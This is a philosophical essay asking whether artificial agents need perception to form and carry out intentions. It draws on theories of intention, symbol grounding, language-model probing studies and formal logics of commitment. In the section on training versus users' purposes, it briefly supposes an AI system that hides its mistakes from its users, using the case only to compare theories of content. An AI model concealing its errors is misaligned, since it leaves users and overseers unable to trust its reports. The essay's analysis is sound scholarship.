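# Is perception of the surroundings necessary for intentional action in artificial agents?

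## What the question asks

An intentional action is something an agent does because it intends to, such as booking a flight or crossing a road. Perception is how an agent takes in its surroundings. In people the two nearly always go together. Someone who means to cross a road, for example, looks at the traffic first. Some computer programs have no eyes, ears or skin, yet they can accept an instruction, write a plan and carry it out over several hours. Their users say that these programs want things and try to do them. The users may be wrong about this. It may also be that an agent can intend something and act on it without perceiving anything, or that the programs do perceive, in a sense of the word that has little to do with eyes.

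The necessity thesis is the claim that intentional action requires perception. "Intention" and "perception" can each mean several things, and the thesis is much more plausible on some readings than on others.

### Intention and aboutness

An intention is a state that commits an agent to doing something. An older word for it is "will". The philosopher Michael Bratman stressed that wanting to do something does not amount to this commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a person who wants clean teeth and knows that only a dentist will clean them, but makes no move towards the dentist until she intends to go.

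Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it is different from intention. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives as examples a belief about the weather in South Bend, the blue stripe on a map that stands for a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge. Even the name "Zeus" has it, since the name purports to be about someone. Intentions have intentionality because they are about what the agent is going to do, but beliefs, fears and perceptions have it too. The belief that it is raining is about the rain but doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns readers against confusing the two words, and the distinction matters for machines. If a system without senses could have no states that are about the world, it could not intend to fly to Rome, since that intention has to be about Rome. But showing that a system has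 states about Rome would not show that any of them is an intention.

A fuel gauge is about petrol only because engineers built it for that purpose and drivers read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something independently of anyone's purposes or interpretation. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that any intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. He accepted that a manufactured thing could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but denied that running a program could supply those powers.

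An intention also seems to need a subject that has it, and philosophers dispute whether that subject must be conscious. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a computer with states that resemble beliefs and desires. When it has certain information, there is an 80% chance that it suppresses a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance that the desire drives its behaviour. The designer therefore does not directly determine what the computer will do, but it is still unclear whether the computer itself controls its behaviour or is only the place where these events happen. Some philosophers would not require a subject at all. Japanese and Buddhist thinkers have discussed the possibility of action without a self.

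### Acting on an intention

A woman at a bus stop raises her arm to stop the bus. That night her arm goes up again because someone tickles her in her sleep. The two movements could be identical, but only the first was something she did intentionally. Ludwig Wittgenstein turned this kind of contrast into the field's standard puzzle by asking what is left over when we take a person's raising her arm and subtract the arm's upward movement.

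According to the causal theory of action, probably the most widely accepted account, a movement is an intentional action when the agent's own mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson, who gave the theory its modern form in 1963, took these states to be a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He later accepted that intentions are states in their own right, and in the version now standard, the desire and belief produce an intention, which produces the movement.

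Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he can get there. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, Davidson argued, that can only be because the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for cream soda did not. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed a similar test for computers, on which an output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

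Davidson also found the theory's main difficulty. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. McCarthy's test has the same weakness. Suppose the climber has already formed the intention to let go, and his horror at it makes his hands open just before he means to. He would have held on without the intention, so the slip passes the test even though it was not intentional.

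Several of the proposed repairs to the causal theory bear on perception. Some philosophers require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go of a rope intentionally would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a safety latch at his hip. Harry Frankfurt required that the mechanism behind the movement guide it while it happens. Both ideas suggest a flow of information from the surroundings to the agent. Alfred Mele's repair does not, since it requires only that forming the intention be the immediate cause of the movement. So whether the causal theory requires perception depends largely on which repair one accepts. Elizabeth Anscombe's rival account instead ties intentional action to a special sense of the question "Why?"

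"Intention" is also ambiguous between prior intention and intention in action, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits to Searle. Someone who decides in January to fly to Rome in May has a prior intention, which she keeps for months, mostly without doing anything about it. When she finally books the flight, an intention in action guides her finger to the payment button and lasts about as long as the movement. Many intentional actions, such as waving to a friend who happens to pass, involve only an intention in action.

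Michael Thompson, who follows Anscombe, denies that a prior intention is a separate state. He holds that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. If he is right, having an intention and carrying it out cannot be sharply separated. Plans that need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon, are hard cases for his view, and so are mistakes. A man who means to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn can no longer be on the way to doing that, yet he still seems to intend it. Thompson's defenders can reply that someone may be on the way only very faintly, or in a badly misdirected way. That reply preserves the theory but concedes that a person can intend something long before there is any visible action for perception to guide. For present purposes, this is enough to treat having an intention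 and carrying it out as different questions.

### Three senses of "perception"

In the thinnest sense, which can be called perception as input, perceiving is receiving signals that depend on the state of the surroundings. A thermostat does this, and so does a salmon returning to its breeding grounds, in the simplified account that Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. The salmon's head swings from side to side as it swims, sampling the water for chemical traces from its earlier journey to the sea, and the fish heads for the side where the traces are stronger.

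Burge does not count what the salmon does as perception. On his view, a perceptual state represents a particular thing as being some way, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Origins of Objectivity* sets out this view at length. His evidence for it is constancy, the ability to represent a thing as the same while the signals from it change greatly. Black newsprint in sunlight reflects far more light than white paper does indoors, yet it still looks black. Explaining this requires states that represent the lightness of the page itself, whereas the salmon's behavior can be explained by its sampling and turning alone.

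Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tie representation to biological function, so their accounts would include much simpler organisms than Burge's does. Burge counts constancies as perceptual only if the mechanism behind them works on representations, so they provide no independent test in disputed cases such as robots.

Perceptual experience is conscious perception, meaning that there is something it is like to have it. Phillips and Block point out in *Debate on Unconscious Perception* that Burge does not make consciousness a condition of perception, so perceptual representation could in principle occur without experience. The usual example is blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the visual area at the back of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts that these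 patients nevertheless point correctly to a light when experimenters ask them to guess where it is. *Phenomenal consciousness* contains a first-hand report of a monkey, Helen, who had lost her primary visual cortex and seemed completely blind a year after the operation. Seven years after her first lessons in reaching for things, she was running around an arena full of obstacles and picking up peanuts.

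Blindsight is a weaker example than its fame suggests. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports the view that these patients have faint conscious vision and are cautious about claiming to see. When they can choose among four grades of clarity instead of just "seen" and "not seen", blindsight seems to disappear. Even if the traditional reading is correct, the patients consciously understood the request and decided to comply, and the unseen light guided only the aim of the hand.

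### Versions of the necessity thesis

The thesis can vary in two ways besides the sense of "perception". An agent might need perception to have an intention at all, or only to carry one out. It might need to perceive now, or only to have perceived in the past. With the three senses of "perception", that makes twelve versions of the thesis.

If the woman with the plan for Rome is in a deep, dreamless sleep in March, she has no perceptual experience, but it would be odd to deny that she still intends to go in May. She would also seem to keep that intention if every signal from her senses were cut off for an hour. So having an intention, at least a prior intention, does not seem to require perceiving at the time. This doesn't show that she could have formed the plan without ever having perceived anything. Dretske's theory of content, one of those Speaks lists, holds that an internal state comes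 to be about something through a "learning period" in which it varies along with that thing. Someone who accepts this theory can say that intention requires past contact with the world but not present contact.

Having the plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow takes no perception today, but carrying it out on time probably requires looking at a clock. Other intentional actions, such as adding two numbers in one's head, don't require looking at anything. So a person may deny that perception is necessary for having intentions but accept that it is necessary for carrying them out, and even then only for certain kinds of action.

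An agent cannot carry out an intention without having it, so anything required for having an intention is also required for carrying it out. The reverse does not follow, because an agent may need more to carry out an intention than to have it. If a robot drops things when someone covers its camera, that is evidence about how it carries out actions, but it does not settle whether the robot had an intention to begin with.

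Some definitions also settle part of the question in advance. O'Brien considers a bee that keeps flying at a barrier between itself and nectar, and concludes that an intentional agent must be able to get around obstacles and revise its information when new information comes in. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, counts an AI system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of environments, to reach coherent goals. It is hard to see how anything could meet either definition without input, so anyone who starts from one of them has already accepted the weakest form of the necessity thesis. However, neither definition mentions experience or requires the input to come through a sense organ.

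### Five test systems

Five systems will serve as test cases, because they differ in what reaches them and in what they can do.

| System | What reaches it from outside while it runs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature of the room | Whether the heating is on |
| Robot arm with no sensors | Nothing | The position of whatever it moves |
| Text-only chatbot | Typed messages | The text on a screen |
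| Software agent with tools | Typed messages and the results of its own commands | Files, bookings, anything its tools can reach |
| Robot with cameras | Images of the scene around it | Objects within its reach |

A thermostat has input and responds to it, but hardly anyone would say that it intends to warm the room. McCarthy came closest, holding that even a thermostat "can be said to have beliefs" where this helps to describe its state. Searle replied that the study of mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. The opposite case is a robot arm that runs through a stored series of movements with no sensors, not even joint sensors to register its own position. If someone has moved the workpiece, the arm closes on nothing and continues the series.

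The chatbot and the software agent both rest on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the network computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text, so a paragraph takes perhaps a hundred rounds or more. During training on a vast amount of human writing, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. Developers then usually train it further with rewards for the kind of answer people prefer. To build a software agent, they put the model in a loop and add text listing the commands it may use, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a program. When the model outputs a command, ordinary software executes it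 and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent booking a flight to Rome might run a search, get a list of fares, try to book one and get an error message because someone else has just taken the seat. That message depends on the state of an airline's database at that moment. The agent therefore receives input and can change its plan in response, without having anything like a sense organ.

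By the same standard, the chatbot has a little input too, since what the user types depends on the user. The leading systems in 2026 also take images and routinely use tools, so a text-only chatbot is a limiting case. It is a useful one because it receives so little input. If it could intend something, that would be evidence against the more demanding versions of the thesis.

Searle argued that adding a camera and motors to a computer program adds no intentionality. He imagined himself inside a robot, following rules in English to match Chinese characters he cannot read to other Chinese characters. Unknown to him, some of the characters come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its legs. He argued that he would understand no more than he would without the camera and motors. Many people reject this argument. But Searle was arguing against the idea that cameras and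 limbs, added to a program, are enough for a mind. The necessity thesis does not claim that they are, so perception could still be necessary for intentional action even if Searle is right about the robot.

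## How an intention can be about the world without senses

An intention to fly to Rome has to be about Rome. Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that nothing gets to be about Rome, or about anything else, without contact with the world through the senses. Together these two claims make a short argument against intentions in a system that has no senses:

1. An intention must be about something.
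2. A system's states can be about something only if the system has senses or once had them.
3. So a system that has never had senses intends nothing.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but people disagree about premise 2, the sensing premise. The words "or once had them" make it compatible with the case of the sleeping woman who still intends to go to Rome in May. Its defenders seldom say what counts as a sense, although much depends on this.

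### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every entry leads to more entries. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings by drawing on what they know about the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks this is impossible for someone with no first language, and he thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", which is also called derived intentionality. In a footnote written decades before large language models, he adds that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

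Harnad's solution is to build meaning from the senses. A system first forms internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which lets it tell one horse from another. It then learns to filter these copies, keeping only the features that distinguish horses from mules and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. Once "horse" and "stripes" both have this kind of basis, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. In Harnad's view, the filtered patterns acquire meaning only when the system can also combine names into descriptions like this one, so a camera alone would not be enough.

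Harnad's zebra example shows that his view is less strict than it first looks. People often intend to do things with objects they have never perceived. A woman who has never been to Rome can intend to go there, and Harnad can accept this as long as the words that explain what Rome is lead back to things she has perceived. On his view, the senses have to supply a basic vocabulary, and the rest can come from description. But he doesn't show that every basic vocabulary has to be sensory.

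Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a mind computing over meaningless symbols could not begin to connect them to the world, because none of its states would be about anything. It would need meaningful symbols from the start. This is convincing if a system grounds its symbols on purpose. But Harnad's horse detector can learn to connect the name to horses without aiming to, through exposure to horses and correction when it gets the name wrong. An infant presumably doesn't set out to ground its first word either.

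Harnad's argument was directed at programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, and he saw neural networks as part of the solution. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that this makes his target narrower than Searle's, which included neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but one that learns only from text still seems limited to relating words to other words. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still defends the argument in this form.

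The best-known version for language models is in *Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, made up of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is something people can use e to convey. Understanding an utterance means working out i from e. A model trained only to predict text is trained on many expressions but never on the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text.

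Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

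Bender and Koller's octopus argument was a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. An octopus that had read every engineering manual could probably say something useful about sticks. But this success doesn't conclusively refute the argument, because Bender and Koller always allowed that text combined with other information could teach some meaning, and today's models also learn from people's ratings of their answers and often from images.

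The other evidence for the sensing premise comes from children, who learn words by attending to the same thing as an adult. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months do not learn a word from someone speaking behind a screen. Davidson similarly held that thought in general requires objects shared with another creature. But the sensing premise is about what is possible for any system, and the toddler experiments only concern how humans learn.

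### The pure thinker

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) argues against the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He counts as sensing anything with at least one of three features: input from outside, sensory experience, or internal representations that resemble what they represent, as pictures do. This broad definition favors his opponents, because the more things count as sensing, the easier it is for their claim to be true.

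Chalmers starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought that this man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him. The man is thinking without using his senses, but he still has them, and could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore needs a more extreme case, a "pure thinker" that can think but has never been able to sense anything and lacks even mental imagery.

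No human being seems to have been a pure thinker, and Chalmers considers it very likely that a person born without any working senses, including bodily ones, would never develop thought. He asks instead whether any possible being could be a pure thinker. Even Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that human thought depends on the senses, believed that angels could think without them.

The argument starts with an imagined AI system that has no inputs or outputs, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. Chalmers holds that anything conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think either that we haven't really conceived of it or that it is impossible anyway. He therefore checks whether there is a defeater in this case.

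The example of water shows how a defeater could work. Before modern chemistry, people could imagine water without hydrogen, but water turned out to be H2O, so water without hydrogen is impossible. Science might similarly discover that all thinking consists in some underlying process that needs senses. A machine without senses would then be doing something that merely resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the word "thinking" works like "water", since we would say that Martians think even if their insides were nothing like ours. He adds that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

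Some psychologists and philosophers, including Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz, argue that human concepts are made of sensory material. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he thinks current evidence on mathematics favours non-sensory representation. Even if every human concept were sensory, we could conclude little about machines from that, and Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind.

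Putnam and Burge argued that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam makes a strong case that a thinker with no connection to water could not think about it. Burge showed that someone can possess even the concept "two" by relying on how other people use the word, but it doesn't follow that this is the only way to possess it. Chalmers also doesn't think that the idea that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind rules out thought without senses. He and Andy Clark made that idea famous, and their argument compares the notebook with ordinary memory, so it assumes that some thinking goes on entirely in the head. Others hold that all thinking involves the body or bodily movement. Chalmers replies that arithmetic may well require mental action, but that it is hard to see why it would require arms and legs.

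In each case Chalmers accepts that some thoughts depend on contact with the world but denies that all of them do. This works well as a reply to the five theories, but the first step of his argument is weaker. Harnad can reply that it is easy to imagine a machine going through the steps of a proof, but that whether its symbols are about numbers is the very point in dispute. There is a decent answer for arithmetic. Arguably there is nothing more to the number two than its place among the other numbers, so if a state plays the role of "two" throughout arithmetic, nothing else is a better candidate for what it is about. That answer does not extend to cats, since there is much more to a cat than its relations to other things. Chalmers says that his arguments are far from conclusive.

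### What it could intend

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have concepts of mathematics, logic, cause, existence, itself and its own thinking. It could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing" either. It could not pick out an object as "that", because it would have nothing in view. It would also probably lack any concept of Barack Obama, since having one seems to require some connection to him.

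Chalmers then adds language to get a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces words through a digital channel without hearing or seeing them. This is the closest match to a text-only language model, though Chalmers does not claim that any language model thinks. When the thinker/talker is told that Obama was president of the United States and comes from Hawaii, it can begin to think about Obama, much as most people who have never met him do. It still can't fully grasp "red", and it can talk about "that person" only when someone who sees the person has mentioned them first.

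Chalmers's address deals mainly with judgments and does not discuss intentions. If we apply his view to intentions, whether a system without senses can have an intention depends on what the intention is about.

The intention to prove that there are infinitely many primes involves only concepts that a pure thinker has. A pure thinker could also carry out this intention, because a proof requires no movement.

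A pure thinker could not intend to have a letter sent to Maria Rossi in Rome, because it has never come across her name. A thinker/talker could form this intention if a user gave it the name and it had learned about letters from reading, even without knowing what paper feels like.

Neither of them could intend to pick up that cup in the way a person at a table does. Thinking of it as "that cup" requires perceiving it, and intending to pick it up requires having something to pick it up with. The thinker/talker could intend that somebody move the cup its user has just mentioned, but this is a different intention. If there turned out to be two cups on the table, it would have to ask which one the user meant, whereas the person at the table already knows which cup she means.

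The sensing premise seems right about the cup but wrong about the theorem. The letter is harder to classify because the thinker/talker receives messages as input, and so perceives in the thinnest sense. The letter is therefore a counterexample to the claim that intention requires sense organs or perceptual experience, but not to the weaker claim that it requires input at some point. Only the theorem counts against the weaker claim, and that case depends on the argument from conceivability.

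### Borrowing other people's words

Kripke and Putnam argued that a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to an occasion when someone gave the thing that name. A speaker who knows almost nothing about the thing, or has the facts wrong, can still refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, extend this to language models, arguing that a model's words can refer to things in the world as long as the model belongs to the community that uses those words.

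On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker she got it from. If a language model needs that intention before its words can refer, then borrowed words can't explain how its intentions come to be about anything. Koch answers that the model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops this requirement, pointing to cases of involuntary reference and to children's use of language. Lederman and Mahowald treat a model as a cultural technology whose output inherits meaning from the text people wrote. They note that new names are a difficulty for their view. A model can introduce names for parts of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, for example, and these names have no earlier use to inherit meaning from.

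Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may have no intentions about those things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) imagine a person who knows no French reading French sentences aloud phonetically. Whether the sentences mean anything when she says them is a separate question from whether she has beliefs and desires. She might say in French that she is going to Rome without planning to go. For an intention to be about Rome, something inside the system has to be about Rome.

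On one theory, what an internal state is about depends on its relations to the system's other internal states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that language models probably capture some of these roles. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. This suits intentions, which are often about things that don't exist yet. A person can even intend to build a perpetual motion machine. But several different things can fit the same pattern of relations, so the pattern alone doesn't determine which of them a state is about. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, included links to sensory input and behaviour among the relevant roles.

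### Inside the models

Researchers can test some of this by looking inside a network. The classic experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs they enclose. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. The version studied in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and learned from games in which every move was chosen at random from the legal ones.

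Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves. To find out how, Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate programs that predict from the network's internal activity whether a given square is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the network had a record of the board, because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activity, learn the rules and work out the board itself. So the researchers changed the activity directly to "flip" a disc inside the network. The network's next predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position, so it was evidently using a record of the board. In another test, the researchers left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network did equally well on those games.

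Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and matched their internal states to the board, without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. The finding is robust, but it has limits. Later analyses suggest that Othello-GPT works out the board from many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than from a single procedure. Othello's notation also describes the game completely, whereas language does not completely describe cats or cities. And because Othello-GPT was trained on random legal moves, its training gave it no reason to try to win. It has internal states about a board it has never seen but, as far as anyone can tell, no intentions about that board.

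Colour is a better test of the sensing premise because a system without eyes should be worst at it. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how text-only models represent colour words with a standard map of colours, on which colours are farther apart the more different they look to people. The two arrangements partly matched. Abdou and colleagues did not expect a complete match, since people's use of colour words depends on much besides what they see.

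Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers on that study, later took Chalmers's side against the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others in a public debate, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the text-only model GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe the 1's position. After examples involving only north and east, it could also answer correctly for south and west. It also handled grids of new sizes and rotated grids, in which the words no longer referred to their usual places. Similarly, given the numerical codes for some reds, it could work out codes for blues.

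The results on the rotated grids are the most informative because GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. It seems to have learned from text how directions relate to each other. It needed examples to connect that knowledge to a particular grid, but a few were enough, much as Chalmers would predict. The results don't suggest that GPT-3 knows what blue looks like.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe the result most relevant to the trip to Rome. Gurnee and Tegmark read the approximate locations of cities and landmarks, and the dates of events, from the internal activity of Llama-2, a model trained on text. A network can thus have a state that reliably corresponds to Rome and places it correctly relative to other cities.

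### Five conditions on representation

Philosophers disagree about what it would take for such a state to be about Rome, so Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet them all.

| Condition | What it demands | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes recover the Othello board |
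| Causal power | Those states affect what the system does | Flipping a disc inside the network changes its moves |
| Ordinary reasoning | They affect it in the way beliefs would | GPT-4 judges what counts as a mop much as people do |
| Structure | Relations between the states mirror relations in the world | The colour and direction studies |
| Selection | Something like evolution favoured the states for what they do | Training keeps settings that reduce the network's errors |

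The evidence is thinnest for ordinary reasoning. Musker and Pavlick found that GPT-4, like people, gave more weight to an object's shape and use than to its maker's intention when deciding whether it was a mop, but they did not conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a model may know that A is B yet fail to recognise that B is A, and that models that do well at navigation tasks can have incoherent internal maps. They regard the conditions as a matter of degree, and concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

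A more serious limitation here is that all five come from theories that explain aboutness in terms of physical processes. Some philosophers think aboutness comes from conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein set these philosophers' theories aside, saying it is hard to tell whether an AI system could satisfy them. So the evidence in the table counts against the sensing premise if sensing means having sense organs, but someone who thinks aboutness begins with experience can accept all of that evidence and still keep the premise.

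Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the grounding objection. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a language model's cat-related states, though not in the way that cats cause a person to see them. Nor does a thing always have to cause the state that represents it. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. They have no firm opinion on the octopus, but they think a capable enough one could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists did about things too small to see. They cite experiments by Shai and colleagues in which networks trained only on the outputs of a hidden process came to represent the probability of each of its hidden states.

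Harnad would presumably ask how the octopus can form these hypotheses if it has no meaningful symbols to state them in. Chalmers's list of non-sensory concepts provides an answer, since "something causes these messages" needs only the concepts of existence, cause and message. Goldstein and Levinstein's last reply, that many models now also process images, helps less. It may answer the objection for those models, but it doesn't challenge the premise that sensing is necessary.

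They stop short of concluding that language models have intentions, because they find the evidence about models' dispositions to act inconclusive.

### Training or the user's purposes

A state can carry information about something without being about it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that usually responds to flies but occasionally to bees. If the state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. Many philosophers explain such mistakes by appealing to the state's function. On this view, the state is about flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, so it is in error when a bee triggers it. Intentions must also allow for error. An agent that books a hotel in Rome, Georgia, has made a mistake only if its intention was about Rome, Italy.

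A language model's states most obviously get their functions from training. But training to predict text might only give them the function of tracking words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a good way to predict words, so training could select for it. Mollo and Millière put more weight on the later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers. Raters reward an answer for being true, and whether it is true depends on more than words. Millière and Buckner conclude that a model needs neither images nor a body for its states to be about the world, and that having them wouldn't guarantee it.

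*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the appeal to history. It argues that AI systems are artefacts, whose functions come from the purposes for which people design, deploy and use them. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then that is its function, whatever task it was trained on. The function of a part of the network is whatever it contributes to answering those questions, even if nobody knows the part exists. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, survives in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The plates had the function of resisting cracks even though the Romans didn't know about them.

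If the content of a machine's states comes from its users' purposes, those states have only derived intentionality, like the needle of a fuel gauge. Adding cameras would not change that, because a robot with cameras is also an artefact. Anyone who thinks a real intention needs original intentionality would then have to deny intentions to all such machines, whether or not they have senses.

Training gives the machine a better claim to content of its own. People choose what to reward, but breeders also chose which dogs to breed, and few would say that a pointer's perception of a bird is about the bird only because of what breeders wanted. The two accounts also differ over a system that comes to pursue something its users don't want, such as hiding its mistakes from them. Such a plan doesn't serve the users' purposes, so it is hard to see how those purposes could make it about anything, except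 perhaps through the ordinary jobs of its parts. If content comes from training, the plan is easier to explain, because similar plans may have earned high ratings.

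## Forming a plan and keeping to it

A system can have states about Rome without intending to go there. An intention also needs commitment, which Bratman (1987) explains through what plans do for the people who make them. He treats an intention as part of a plan, usually an incomplete one. Someone who decides in January to fly to Rome in May may not have chosen a flight or a hotel yet.

Her plan still changes her reasoning straight away. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman writes that partial plans settle practical questions, raise problems about means and filter the possible solutions. The woman stops asking whether to go to Rome and starts asking how to get there. If a friend invites her to a wedding in Oslo that same week, she can't simply add it to her plans, however much she would like to go. She can want to be in Rome and in Oslo on the same day, but she can't sensibly intend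 both.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that intending is nothing more than having the right desires and beliefs. He points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that they find equally attractive. Suppose a woman can fly to Rome at nine or at ten and has no reason to prefer either flight. When she settles on the nine o'clock flight, she has a new intention, although she doesn't want that flight any more than she did before.

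Deciding in advance also saves thought. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) stress that no agent, human or robot, can do unlimited computation in a fixed time. Someone who reconsidered the whole trip every morning would have little time left to prepare for it. So a plan should be fairly stable. According to a review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a person needs a special reason to give up a plan, and the plan has to make sense given her beliefs about the world around her.

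This last demand is the closest Bratman's theory comes to requiring perception, but it falls well short because the plan only has to fit her beliefs, whether or not they are true. If her airline went bankrupt an hour ago and she hasn't heard, she hasn't made a mistake in planning. Someone who thinks that beliefs about the world require senses can still say that planning a trip requires them too, but that requirement comes from the sensing premise again, not from the theory of planning.

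### An agent that gets no news

In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned some of Bratman's ideas into logic. They wanted to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their definition of a "persistent goal", which in a more compact notation is:

PG(p) = G(Lp) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ [(B(p) ∨ B(□¬p)) ≺ ¬G(Lp)]

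Here p is what the agent wants to bring about, G means having a goal, B means believing, L means "later" and ≺ means "comes before". The first two parts mean that the agent has the goal that p will be true later and believes that p isn't true yet. The third part means that before the agent gives up the goal, it will come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true (□¬p). On this theory, to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it just after believing that one was about to do it. The condition about belief excludes things the agent does by accident.

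Suppose a user asks a software agent on Monday to get a letter to Maria Rossi in Rome. The agent orders a printed letter from a postal service. Its incoming connection then fails, so it can still send messages but cannot receive them. The letter arrives on Thursday, and Maria reads it.

On Monday the agent's goal is for Maria to have the letter, and it believes that she doesn't have it yet. It receives no information on Thursday, so it still believes that she doesn't have it. Since it also doesn't believe that delivery is impossible, it isn't allowed to drop the goal. If its program makes it try again every day, Maria will keep receiving copies of the same letter.

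The agent needed input to learn about Maria, but not to keep the intention afterwards. However, it has no way to find out that it has succeeded. The overview *Cohen and Levesque* lists seven properties that the two men took from Bratman and wanted any theory of intention to capture. One is that agents track whether their intentions are succeeding and tend to try again if an attempt fails. An agent that receives no messages can't track this for a letter, but it can for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because it can check the proof itself.

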